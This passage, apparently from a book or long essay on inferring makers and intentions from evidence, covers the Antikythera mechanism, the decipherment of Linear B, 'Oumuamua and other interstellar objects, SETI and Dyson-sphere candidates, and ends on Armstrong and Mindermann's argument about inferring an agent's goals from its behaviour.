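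*A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) proposed a complete set of planetary gears, starting from two numbers in the inscriptions, 462 for Venus and 442 for Saturn. The Babylonians had an accurate rule for Venus, in which the planet repeats its motion relative to the Sun 720 times in 1,151 years. But 1,151 is prime, so the rule would have needed a gear with at least 1,151 teeth, which would have been impossibly large. The number 462 fits a different rule, 289 repetitions in 462 years. This is very nearly the same rate, and a maker can build it from small gears, since 289 is 17 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11.

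The need for small gears explains why the maker used such an unfamiliar rule. But the team already knew both inscribed numbers when they worked out how the maker might have found them, so fitting Venus and Saturn was accommodation rather than prediction. They used the same method to get 480 years for Mercury, whose number nobody can read. A fragment with 480 on it would be weak evidence for their method, because the maker could have copied that figure from the Babylonians, who already used it. The team also added a pointer for the places where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, and acknowledged that they had no direct physical evidence for it.

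### Counting the holes beneath the calendar ring

The front of the mechanism has a movable ring marked with the Egyptian months. The Egyptian year had exactly 365 days, so the calendar slipped by a day every four years. Researchers supposed that users corrected it by turning the ring one day and pinning it through a row of holes beneath. If so, there should have been 365 holes. Only part of the row survives, but in 2006 Freeth and colleagues estimated that the full circle had between 363 and 365.

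In 2020 Chris Budiselic and colleagues published measurements of 81 holes from new X-ray images and argued that the complete ring had 354, the number of days in 12 lunar months. Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, analysed the same measurements using Bayes's theorem. They assumed that the maker wanted evenly spaced holes on a circle, and allowed for slight shifts between the pieces of the broken ring. They found that the maker had kept to the circle much more accurately than to even spacing, perhaps by scratching the circle before punching the holes. Treating these two kinds of error separately made their estimate of the number of holes about three times as precise.

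They gave every number of holes the same prior. For the last column of the table, they left out two very short pieces and the holes next to a break, because those holes may have moved.

| Holes in the full circle | Probability, using every piece with more than one hole | Probability, leaving out less reliable holes |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| 354 | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| 355 | 28.2% | 22.5% |
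| 356 | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| 360 | 0.08% | 0.01% |

On the fuller data, 354 holes are about 229 times as probable as 360, but 355 are about one and a half times as probable as 354. Woan and Bayley call 365 "not plausible". Extending the bell curve they fitted to the results would make 354 about 30 billion times as probable as 365, but this figure depends on the extreme tail of the curve, where a small error in their assumptions could change it enormously.

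The measurements are therefore strong evidence against 365 but don't show that the number is exactly 354. People choose 354 over 355 because they know of a 354-day calendar, which is a reason to give 354 a higher prior. Woan and Bayley add that they can't be sure the spacing was even all the way round, since most of the ring is missing.

Other researchers still use 365. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) describes a reconstruction with 365 holes. Its builders often forgot whether they had already turned the ring on their working models, and they concluded that the original must have had a small dial to remind the user. This prediction of a missing part is weak, because an ancient user could have written a note instead. Voulgaris, Mouratidis and Vossinakis (2025), in *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front Dial Parts*, also divide the year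 into 365 equal steps, and say that their design needs the fewest assumptions. They could be right about the marks on the front even if there weren't 365 holes, but anyone who argues for 365 holes needs to explain the spacing of the surviving holes.

### Whether the gears would have jammed

The mechanism's teeth are triangular, unlike the curved teeth of modern gears, so each gear speeds up and slows down a little as its teeth engage. Szigety and Arenas (2025) simulated this effect in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*. Perfectly made triangular teeth hardly affected the pointers. When they added the uneven tooth spacing that the astronomer Mike Edmunds had measured in the surviving gears, 90% of their 30 simulations jammed. The gears for the eclipse dial ran for an average of only 121 days, though an eclipse cycle takes 18 years.

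Szigety and Arenas conclude that either the mechanism never worked or its teeth were originally more even. They doubt that anyone would have built such an elaborate device that didn't work. Two thousand years of corrosion may have deformed the gears, many of them are incomplete, and the scans may not show exactly where each tooth ends.

We know that the gears corroded, whatever we think they were for, so the assumption that corrosion caused the errors has some of the independent support that Sober asks for. That makes it more than an excuse to protect the hypothesis that the mechanism worked. It's less clear that corrosion can cause errors of this size. Researchers could find out by making replica gears, measuring them, corroding them in salt water and then scanning them. Even if the mechanism jammed, the tooth counts would still be good evidence of what its maker was trying to do.

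### Linear B and the tripod tablet

Scribes in Crete and mainland Greece used a script called Linear B on clay tablets more than 3,000 years ago. Modern scholars could easily tell that people had written the tablets, but at first they didn't know the language. A proposed decipherment is a very detailed hypothesis about the writers' intentions, since it assigns a sound to each sign.

The English architect Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. The University of Cambridge credits much of his success to earlier work, especially by the American scholars Alice Kober and Emmett Bennett. Bennett established which marks were different signs and which were variants of the same one. Before he knew any of the sounds, Ventris arranged the signs in a grid, with those that seemed to share a consonant in the same row and those that seemed to share a vowel in the same column. Once he had guessed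 a few sounds from Cretan place names, he could work out many others from the grid.

In *The Decipherment of Linear B*, Chadwick (1970) describes how Greek words began to appear, such as *ko-wo* for "boy". Linguists could tell from later dialects that the early Greek form was *korwos*, with a *w* that most dialects lost. But to read *ko-wo* as *korwos*, Ventris had to assume that the scribes left out the *r* and the final *s*, and he warned that the Greek solution might still end in absurdities.

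John Chadwick, a Cambridge linguist, heard Ventris explain his theory on the radio that summer. He copied the grid and within four days was convinced that Ventris was mostly right. He collected 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris hadn't noticed. Chadwick had started from Ventris's grid and was looking for Greek, so both men could have made the same mistakes. He therefore went too far in thinking that if they had reached the same values independently, either the values were right or Ventris had planted the evidence.

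By November 1952 they had finished an article that gave sounds for 65 signs and set out the spelling rules. Scribes left out many consonants, so *to-so* could stand for several forms of the Greek word for "so much". This made the rules loose enough to cause concern that someone using them might find Greek words in a text that wasn't Greek.

A tablet from Pylos, in southern Greece, provided a better test. The American archaeologist Carl Blegen had excavated it in 1952, but Ventris and Chadwick hadn't used it to work out the sounds. The tablet lists vessels, with a drawing beside each entry. According to the article *PY Ta 641*, named after the tablet's catalogue number, Blegen sent Ventris a copy in May 1953 and pointed out that the words matched the drawings. Next to the three-legged cauldrons, the signs read *ti-ri-po-de*, or "tripods". Other entries describe vessels with four, three or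 no handles, and the drawings beside them show the same number.

The classicist A. J. Beattie conceded that this tablet had probably persuaded more scholars than anything else, but he put the match down to chance and to the many readings the decipherment allowed. As a rough check, if there were 60 signs, all equally common, they would make about 13 million possible four-sign words. Even if 100 of these could pass for "tripods", a wrong set of sounds would produce one of them in a given place only about once in 130,000 times. Beattie would also have to explain the handles. His objection is stronger against the words Ventris had used to work out the sounds, because Ventris could adjust the sounds until those words looked Greek, whereas he hadn't yet seen this tablet.

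Some spellings did not match what linguists expected. The early Greek word for "on account of" should have contained a *w*, for example, but the scribes wrote *e-ne-ka*. Chadwick thought that either the linguists were wrong or the word had lost its *w* early for some special reason.

### A claimed prediction about useless DNA

Advocates of intelligent design say that their hypothesis also makes successful predictions. One concerns DNA with no known function, which biologists nicknamed "junk". In 1998 Dembski wrote in the magazine *First Things* that we should expect a lot of useless DNA if organisms evolved, but as much functional DNA as possible if they were designed. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large survey of the human genome, reported that about 80% of the genome takes part in some biochemical activity. Advocates of design claimed this as a success.

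Dembski made the prediction well before the survey, so he can't have fitted it to the results. But it's doubtful that the prediction came true. Cells may copy a stretch of DNA without benefiting from it. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues compared human DNA with that of other mammals, looking for stretches where natural selection had removed harmful changes, and estimated that these make up only about 8% of the human genome.

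The claim that someone designed living things also doesn't by itself imply how much of their DNA would have a function, so Dembski has to assume that the designer disliked waste and that little useless DNA has built up since. Human designers often leave waste behind, as when programmers keep old code that no longer does anything. Babylonian texts show that ancient astronomers used the cycles on the Antikythera mechanism, but we have no comparable evidence that a designer of organisms would have avoided waste.

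If advocates do commit to a thrifty designer, we can test the claim, just as *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* maintains we can test design in general. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a human. Advocates would need to show that the onion uses all of it, or explain why the designer was thrifty with people and not with onions. Natural selection can also keep DNA compact where extra DNA is a disadvantage, and many bacteria have very little unused DNA. So even if most human DNA turned out to have a function, that would be only a weak reason to prefer design.

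## Judging claims of alien artefacts

Carvers, scribes and clockmakers certainly existed, so the only question was whether one of them had made a particular thing. Astronomers who look for alien technology don't know whether any makers exist. They can still compare likelihoods, and they look for things that a civilisation might produce but nature would not.

### Why searches listen for a simple tone

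Most radio searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) look for narrow-band signals, which put nearly all their power into a tiny range of frequencies, like a steady whistle. In *SETI and Intelligent Design*, Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, says he would take such a signal as evidence of a transmitter because no known astrophysical process produces one. Even masers, clouds of gas that amplify radio waves and are the most efficient natural emitters, spread their power over a range of frequencies hundreds of times wider. Shostak is replying to advocates of intelligent design, who have claimed that SETI supports their reasoning because astronomers would infer a mind from a complex message. He answers that a steady tone is hardly complex, and that the receivers would mostly miss any message it carried.

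We also have some reason to expect a sender to use such a tone. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) notes that narrow-band signals need little energy and lose little of it on the way. Saving energy is useful whatever the sender wants to say, just as gears were useful to the makers of Yudkowsky's alien machine whatever it was for. Human engineers have chosen narrow-band signals for all our spacecraft.

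*SETI vs ID* (The Panda's Thumb, 2005) reports that Dembski, replying to Shostak, said his own criterion also covers narrow-band signals. He is right if "complex" only means improbable without a mind, but then calling such a signal complex adds nothing to the judgement that nature is unlikely to produce it.

### The first pulsars

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed an odd flickering in the records of a new radio telescope designed by her supervisor, Antony Hewish. Penny (2013), in *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, reconstructs how the group investigated it. In late November a faster recorder showed that the flickering consisted of short, extremely regular pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. Early in December, their colleague John Pilkington found that the signal occupied only a narrow band, which swept downwards in frequency much as military radar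 does. The group had been joking about "little green men", but for about three weeks some of its leaders seriously considered the possibility.

Hewish reasoned that anyone sending the pulses would probably live on a planet, and that the planet's orbit around its star would make the pulses arrive slightly closer together and then slightly further apart. For a planet moving as fast as the Earth, the interval would change by up to one part in 10,000. He timed the pulses for several weeks and found no sign of this variation.

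Meanwhile, Bell found a second source in another part of the sky. She thought it very unlikely that two civilisations would choose the same improbable frequency and the same time to signal Earth. Another colleague, Peter Scheuer, explained the narrow band. Gas between the stars slows low frequencies more than high ones, so a pulse that starts at many frequencies at once reaches us as a sweep from high to low frequencies.

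Aliens might have transmitted from a spacecraft, or set up several beacons, so neither the timing nor the second source ruled them out. But both were more probable if the pulses came from some kind of natural object, and Scheuer had removed much of the original reason for suspecting a transmitter. The group gave up the idea in the first week of January. Only later that month did Hewish think of neutron stars, the tiny, dense remains of dead stars. (Ryle, who led the group, still listed aliens as a possibility in a letter of 9 February, though he thought they could perhaps be discounted.)

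For a week or two, the astronomers favoured a natural explanation although they did not yet have a specific one. Philosophers call an explanation that nobody has yet thought of an unconceived alternative, and the dispute over 'Oumuamua depends largely on how much probability to give to such alternatives.

### What was strange about 'Oumuamua

On 19 October 2017, astronomers using the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii discovered 'Oumuamua, the first object known to have entered the Solar System from outside. It was already moving away from the Sun and became 100 times fainter within a month, so astronomers had little time to study it. *The Natural History of 'Oumuamua* ('Oumuamua ISSI Team, 2019) reviews their observations.

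'Oumuamua's brightness varied more than tenfold as it turned, which suggests it was either at least six times as long as it was wide or very flat. Hardly any known asteroids vary so much. 'Oumuamua was also found surprisingly early, since astronomers had predicted that Pan-STARRS probably wouldn't find an interstellar object within ten years.

Most puzzlingly, something besides gravity was pushing 'Oumuamua away from the Sun. The push was only about a twelve-hundredth as strong as the Sun's pull, but the measurements left very little doubt that it was real. This often happens to comets, because sunlight turns their ice into gas, which pushes on them as it escapes. But telescopes detected no gas or fine dust around 'Oumuamua.

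### Loeb's solar sail

The astronomers Bialy and Loeb (2018), in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?*, proposed that sunlight itself was pushing the object. Light exerts a slight pressure, which falls with the square of the distance from the Sun, as the extra acceleration seemed to. The acceleration it causes is:

a = [L / (4πr²c)] × (A / m) × C

Here L is the Sun's power, r the distance from the Sun, c the speed of light, A the area facing the Sun and m the object's mass. C lies between 1 and 2 for a flat sheet, depending on how much light it reflects. To match the measured acceleration, the sheet would need a mass of about one kilogram per square metre. If its material was between one and three times as dense as water, it would be between 0.3 and 0.9 mm thick.

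No known asteroid or comet is anywhere near as light for its area. Bialy and Loeb concluded that if sunlight was responsible, either an unknown natural process had made the sheet or someone had built it. An artificial sheet might have been a discarded light sail (a thin sheet that sunlight pushes through space) or, more exotically, a working probe. But they calculated the thickness, which nobody has measured, by assuming that sunlight caused the acceleration, so it isn't further evidence for a sail.

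Avi Loeb made a stronger case in his book *Extraterrestrial* (2021), where he estimated the chance that a comet would look like 'Oumuamua. He put the chance of its shape, rotation and brightness at one in a million. Escaping gas should usually change a comet's spin, and he thought that perhaps one comet in a thousand would keep a steady spin. Gas also tends to escape in jerks, so he put the chance of such a smooth push at another one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one in a trillion.

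Multiplying the probabilities of the features is valid only if the features are independent. But gas seeping gently from most of a comet's surface might leave its spin steady and also push it smoothly. If half of the comets with a steady spin also had a smooth push, the final factor would be one in two instead of one in a thousand, and the result would be one in two billion instead of one in a trillion. Fire investigators made a similar mistake when they treated several effects of flashover as independent evidence of arson.

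The rates are also uncertain because they come from comets in which astronomers have seen ordinary activity, and those are at least ten times larger than 'Oumuamua, which was perhaps 100 metres across. Nobody knows how often comets of 'Oumuamua's size spin steadily.

The sail explanation also has problems. According to the 'Oumuamua ISSI Team, a sail would have had to keep facing the Sun to get the necessary push, but the object's changing brightness shows that it was turning. Such a thin sheet would also have had to stay almost edge-on to the Earth to vary so much in brightness, and nobody had shown that any orientation would meet both requirements. The team rejected Loeb's claim that the object was unusually shiny, because the data fit an ordinary dark surface. The object's path was close to what other astronomers had predicted for natural interstellar objects eight months before anyone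 saw it.

Curran (2021), in *'Oumuamua as a light sail*, adds that people overestimate how fast such sails can go. 'Oumuamua approached the Solar System at 26 km a second. At that speed, the journey from even the nearest star takes about 48,000 years. This makes it less plausible that someone sent 'Oumuamua as a probe to visit us, but it doesn't count against the idea that it is drifting rubbish.

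### A rocket booster that behaved like 'Oumuamua

In September 2020, Pan-STARRS found another object, 2020 SO, that sunlight was pushing away from the Sun with no sign of escaping gas. It turned out to be part of a rocket that launched a mission to the Moon in 1966. Loeb took this as support for his method, since it showed that such a push can reveal a thin, light artefact.

The booster shows that artefacts can behave in this way, which helps in estimating the likelihood but not the prior. Astronomers knew that people had launched rockets and left parts of them near the Earth's orbit, whereas 'Oumuamua came from another star.

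Astronomers have since found several "dark comets", objects orbiting the Sun that accelerate in this way without visible gas or dust. The 2026 paper *Is the Dark Comet 1998 KY26 the Spacecraft Phobos 1?* considers whether some of them are also lost human spacecraft. Phobos 1 was a Soviet probe that lost contact on its way to Mars in 1988. The Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2 is due to visit 1998 KY26, so astronomers will be able to see what it is. If it is rock or ice, they will have a nearby example of a natural object that accelerates without a visible tail.

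### Nitrogen, hydrogen and water ice

Several teams have proposed natural explanations for 'Oumuamua's acceleration, most of them involving a gas that telescopes would have missed:

- **Solid hydrogen.** Seligman and Laughlin (2020), in *Evidence that 1I/2017 U1 ('Oumuamua) was composed of molecular hydrogen ice*, calculated that evaporating hydrogen would give the right push and wear the object into a long shape. But it's hard to see how hydrogen ice would form in the first place.
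- **Buried water ice.** *Tidal fragmentation as the origin of 1I/2017 U1 ('Oumuamua)* (2020) proposes that a star tore a larger body into long fragments, and that about 1,200 tonnes of water then escaped from just below the surface of one of them. Others have calculated that sunlight could not evaporate enough water to explain more than about half of the push.
- **Solid nitrogen.** In *1I/'Oumuamua as an N2 ice fragment of an exo-Pluto surface* (2021), Alan Jackson and Steven Desch argue that 'Oumuamua was a chip of nitrogen ice, which covers most of Pluto, from a similar planet elsewhere. Evaporation would have kept it below about −220°C even as it passed closer to the Sun than Mercury does. Collisions would have to produce enough of these chips for Pan-STARRS to have had a fair chance of finding one.

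Bergner and Seligman (2023), in *Acceleration of 1I/'Oumuamua from radiolytically produced H2 in H2O ice*, explain the acceleration by assuming only an icy body much like an ordinary comet. Over millions of years in space, cosmic rays would have split some of its water and left hydrogen trapped in the ice. Laboratory experiments show that this happens, and that the hydrogen escapes when the ice warms to between about −258 and −133°C. The Sun could have warmed the top few metres enough to release it. None of the instruments that observed 'Oumuamua could have detected hydrogen, and such a light gas would carry away little dust.

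The calculation works for a wide range of sizes and depths, provided there were about three or four hydrogen molecules for every ten of water. Experiments have produced up to 3.5 for every ten, but nobody knows how much hydrogen cosmic rays would produce in a real comet. Bergner and Seligman knew about the acceleration before they devised the explanation, so they accommodated it rather than predicting it. They do predict that other small comets from far away will accelerate in the same way, even if they have little or no visible tail. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile may find enough of them to test this.

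Astronomers haven't settled on any of these. The review *The evolution of exocomets and their source populations* (2026) describes the substance behind the acceleration as a matter of debate, and *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) calls the object "unresolved and contested". Matthew Knight, one of the ISSI team's organisers, said in the University of Maryland's *'Oumuamua is Not an Alien Spacecraft* that if astronomers found 10 or 20 more interstellar objects and 'Oumuamua still looked unusual, they would have to re-examine their explanations.

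### Why a possible natural explanation isn't enough

The philosopher Christopher Cowie also thinks we should reject Loeb's hypothesis, but in *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence* he finds the usual reason inadequate. The ISSI team concluded that a natural object could explain every puzzle. Loeb never denied that this was possible, but he said it was extremely improbable, and the team's list of open questions included the object's shape, rotation and origin. To answer him, the team would have to show that a natural explanation was probable, or that his own was no better.

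Cowie argues that Loeb's explanation depends on a prior probability that nobody can supply. Suppose Cowie comes home and hears church music, which his grandfather used to play. His grandfather's presence would explain the music very well, but his grandfather is dead. Similarly, a sail might explain the acceleration very well, but it is a good explanation only if there is a fair chance of meeting an alien sail in the Solar System.

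We don't know whether any other civilisation exists that could have made artefacts. Cowie cites a study that multiplied the factors thought to determine the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, drawing each at random from the range of published estimates. The median result was 0.32 civilisations besides ours, and in 38% of cases the number was so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe. Even if civilisations are common, their artefacts may be very hard to find. If a million planets had each launched something like Voyager 2, we would probably never find one of the probes, because space is so large and the probes are so small.

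Loeb also appealed to Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true. But Loeb had only found the natural explanations improbable, and the alien one might be even less probable. Dembski's filter has the same weakness.

Cowie also argues that Loeb hasn't eliminated the explanations nobody has thought of. Engineers know roughly what can make a bridge collapse, but astronomers know far less about small objects from other stars. The astronomer Karen Meech told Cowie that astronomers have almost never studied anything of 'Oumuamua's size, because such objects are so faint. She also mentioned Saturn's moon Pan, whose strange flattened shape nobody could explain until researchers had run many simulations.

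### A calculation with three hypotheses

We can use invented numbers to see how much these two arguments matter. Suppose the prior probability is one in a million for an artefact, about 0.9 for a known natural cause and about 0.1 for an unconceived one. We then need the probability of 'Oumuamua's odd features under each explanation. For a known cause, we accept Loeb's figure of one in a trillion. For an artefact we use 0.1, because most artefacts wouldn't look like this, and for an unconceived cause we use 0.001.

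| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Known natural cause | About 0.9 | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 1.1 trillion | About 1 in 110 million |
| Unconceived natural cause | About 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% |

The observations have made an artefact about 1,000 times more probable, but still very improbable. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

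| Change | Probability of an artefact |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Leave out unconceived causes | 99.999% |
| Prior of an unconceived cause is 0.01 | 1% |
| Likelihood under an unconceived cause is 1 in a million | 50% |
| Prior of an artefact is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Prior of an artefact is 1 in a billion | 0.0001% |
| Likelihood under a known cause is 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| Likelihood under a known cause is 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |

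If the only possible explanations were an artefact and a known natural cause, Loeb would be right to be almost certain that the object was an artefact, even with a prior of one in a million for an artefact. But if it could also have a cause nobody has thought of, he would have to give that possibility a prior of no more than one in 10,000 to reach even odds on an artefact, with the other inputs unchanged. That prior is far too low because nobody had seen this kind of object before.

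His critics could even accept the figure of one in a trillion, since making it a thousand times larger hardly affects the result. The figure matters only if a known cause is reasonably likely to produce what astronomers saw. Trapped hydrogen may be such a cause, but nobody had proposed it for 'Oumuamua when Bialy and Loeb wrote their paper, so at that time it would have belonged in the third row of the first table.

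Sober's objection to design arguments also applies to the figure of 0.001, since it's just as hard to say what an unknown natural process would produce as what an unknown designer would. Astronomers have often found natural causes for things they couldn't at first explain, such as pulsars and the shape of Pan, and they have never confirmed an alien artefact. This record justifies a generous allowance for natural causes nobody has thought of, but we can't use it to choose between a likelihood of one in a thousand and one in a million. The probability that the object is an artefact is 0.1% with the first figure and 50% with the second.

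Cowie admits that, "to some degree", his argument lets Loeb's opponents defend a natural explanation whatever astronomers observe. But some observations could still favour an artefact. If 'Oumuamua had sent a narrow-band transmission that counted through the prime numbers, an artefact would have become the best explanation, because any natural cause, known or unknown, would have been so unlikely to produce that signal. He also thinks the case for an artefact could strengthen as astronomers learn more about what nature can do, since that leaves less room for natural causes nobody has thought of. The discovery of microbes on Mars might raise the prior probability of an artefact by suggesting that life is common. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, tries to raise it with a theory of what any advanced civilisation would do.

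### 3I/ATLAS

Astronomers found the second interstellar object, the comet 2I/Borisov, in 2019, and the third, 3I/ATLAS, on 1 July 2025. Later that month, Loeb and two colleagues asked in a paper whether 3I/ATLAS was alien technology, though they described the paper as largely a pedagogical exercise. One of their arguments was that the object's path lay within 5° of the plane of the Earth's orbit, but that it travelled in the opposite direction to the Earth. They put the chance of this at about 0.2%.

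The 0.2% figure is correct for a randomly tilted path, but it counts only paths that run opposite to the planets' direction. If 3I/ATLAS had travelled in the same direction as the planets, that might have seemed just as suspicious, and the chance of either is about 0.4%. Suppose we accept 0.2% anyway, and that an alien craft would certainly have taken this path. The odds of an artefact rather than a comet then rise by a factor of 500, which raises a prior of one in a million to about one in 2,000. Even this is too high, because people who examine an object's path, colour, size and composition are likely to find something unusual about it.

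Loeb's colleagues have also proposed a Loeb Scale for deciding which interstellar objects deserve further tests. They put Borisov at level 0 and 3I/ATLAS at level 4. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* explains that these levels are not probabilities that someone made the object. Pointing a telescope at something that is almost certainly a comet can be sensible if the observation takes few resources and the opportunity won't come again.

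Unlike 'Oumuamua, 3I/ATLAS plainly behaved like a comet. *Time-Domain Photometry and Activity Evolution of Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS with BHTOM* (2026) reports that astronomers detected signs of water coming from it when it was 3.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. It had a coma, the cloud of gas and dust around an active comet. *Non-Gravitational Acceleration in 3I ATLAS* (2025) describes its slight acceleration as consistent with escaping gas, which in this case astronomers could see. NASA officials said in November 2025 that the object was a comet.

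Radio astronomers still searched 3I/ATLAS for transmissions. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) describes a search on 18 December 2025, the day before the object came closest to the Earth. The main difficulty was distinguishing a transmission from the narrow-band signals that people make. The astronomers pointed the telescope at the object for five minutes, then away for five, and repeated this three times with each of four receivers. A transmission from the object should vanish when the telescope points elsewhere, but interference from the Earth usually remains.

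The software recorded 471,198 signals. Only nine passed this test, and the astronomers examined each one and traced them all to interference. They concluded that, at the frequencies they searched, nothing on 3I/ATLAS was broadcasting steadily in all directions with more than 0.1 watts, about a tenth of the power of a mobile phone. Two earlier searches had also found no credible signal. One, described in *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues, 2025), used the Allen Telescope Array in California, and the other used the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa. *Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes a later search for signals that repeat at regular intervals, made with FAST, a very large radio telescope in China.

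How strongly silence counts against an artefact depends on the kind of artefact. If half of all alien probes would be broadcasting in this way, finding nothing halves the odds that the object is a probe. It doesn't change the odds of a dead sail, which would be silent anyway. The gas is better evidence, because a comet was bound to release it and we would not expect a sail to.

### The Dyson-sphere candidates

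In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilisations that surround their star with structures to collect its energy. These structures, now called Dyson spheres, would absorb starlight and give off the energy as heat, so the star would look unusually bright in infrared light whatever the builders used the energy for.

In 2024 a team called Project Hephaistos searched data on about five million stars and found seven whose infrared light looked like what a Dyson sphere would give off. All seven were red dwarfs, which are small and cool. The team had ruled out some natural causes, including warm discs of dust around the stars.

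Within weeks, Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion suggested another cause in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024). They reported radio sources very close to three of the seven candidates, A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely emit such strong radio waves, but distant galaxies often do. A galaxy full of warm dust would also shine in infrared, and the infrared images are too coarse to separate it from a star almost directly in front of it. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025), a closer study of G, raises the possibility that all seven are ordinary stars with such galaxies behind them.

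This coincidence would be unlikely for any particular star, but the team had searched millions. If one star in a million had a dusty galaxy in the right place, we should expect about five among five million. The collectors of eoliths had likewise picked out a few suggestive stones from an enormous number.

*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checked nine candidates, including some added since 2024. If the infrared light comes from the star, its position should match the star's exactly. The researchers compared the two positions, allowing for each star's movement between observations, and looked for other objects nearby in older images.

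| Candidates | Evidence of a background object |
|---|---|
| B and C | Significant |
| A | Suggestive |
| E, F, H and J | Marginal |
| D and I | None obvious |

D and I are therefore the best places to look next, but a faint galaxy could still lie behind either of them. Sharper infrared images could show whether the heat comes from the star or from something beside it. If it comes from the star, astronomers will still have to ask what besides an alien artefact could warm so much material around a red dwarf.

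## Inferring goals and beliefs in order to forecast decisions

Inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions poses an identification problem, because more than one combination fits what the agent did. Suppose a woman has two bottles in front of her, one containing water and the other poison, and she raises the left one to drink. She probably wants water and believes that the left bottle contains it, but she would do the same if she wanted poison and believed it was there.

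The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts if somebody now tells her what is in the bottle.

| What she wants | What she believed | If she learns that the left bottle holds water | If she learns that it holds poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | The left bottle holds water | Drinks from it | Switches to the right bottle |
| Poison | The left bottle holds poison | Switches to the right bottle | Drinks from it |

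She is equally likely to raise the left bottle under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and we can't tell from the action which is right. We expect her to want water because we know few people want poison. This is a prior, and we may not have such a prior for an agent unlike any we have met.

We could settle the matter by watching what she does when she learns what's in the bottle. It's harder to settle if she might also be bad at getting what she wants.

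### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn about the goals of an agent who may be irrational. They gave the observer a huge advantage by supposing that he already knows what the agent would do in every situation. He only has to split this behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function R, which gives every possible action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The other is a planner p, which turns these values into actions and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. If π is the agent's behaviour, the two parts fit it when:

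p(R) = π

Every reward function passes this test, because some planner would produce the same behaviour from it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of a planner and a reward function that anyone can construct from the behaviour alone. They apply to the woman with the bottles as follows.

| Kind of agent | Value of the left bottle | Value of the right bottle | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
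| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value |
| Without a goal | 0 | 0 | Takes the left bottle whatever the values |

All three agents take the left bottle. To extend the first pair to the rest of her life, the observer assigns a value of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The second pair reverses the sign of every value and has her choose the option with the lowest value. In the third, she cares about nothing and behaves as she does anyway.

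These goals are artificial, but we can reverse a more familiar one in the same way. A strong chess player's moves could mean that she wants to win and is good at it, or that she wants to lose and is so bad at losing that she keeps playing excellent moves.

Most people would reject the second account of the chess player as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this response by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue in three steps:

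1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be used to reproduce it, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. Each of the three artificial pairs needs only the program for the behaviour and a few extra lines. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. The pair we would consider correct is longer, because it also has to specify where the agent falls short of her goals and by how much.

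In an experiment that illustrates the third step, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To describe the buyers fully, we would have to determine how much of each price came from this bias, and why the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can't work this out from the prices alone.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from mistakes. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they admit that someone could design a language in which the correct pair is very short. But their result about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that picks the lowest value is about as long as one that picks the highest, so we can't use a preference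 for simplicity to determine whether the chess player wants to win or lose.

This matters a lot to anyone who wants to help her, because a helper with the wrong theory would sabotage her games. It matters less to a forecaster, because all the pairs reproduce the same behaviour. An observer who knew what she would do in every situation could forecast her moves without knowing what she wanted.

A real forecaster doesn't know that much. He has seen the chess player in a few situations and has to predict what she will do in others, so his choice of explanation matters. Suppose she takes a course that makes her better at pursuing her goals. If she wants to win, she will win more often, and if she wants to lose, she will start losing. The explanation without a goal gives no forecast, because it doesn't connect what she did before the course with what she will do afterwards.

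People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what it is reasonable to want and how a roughly rational person behaves.

### Assuming that the agent is mostly right

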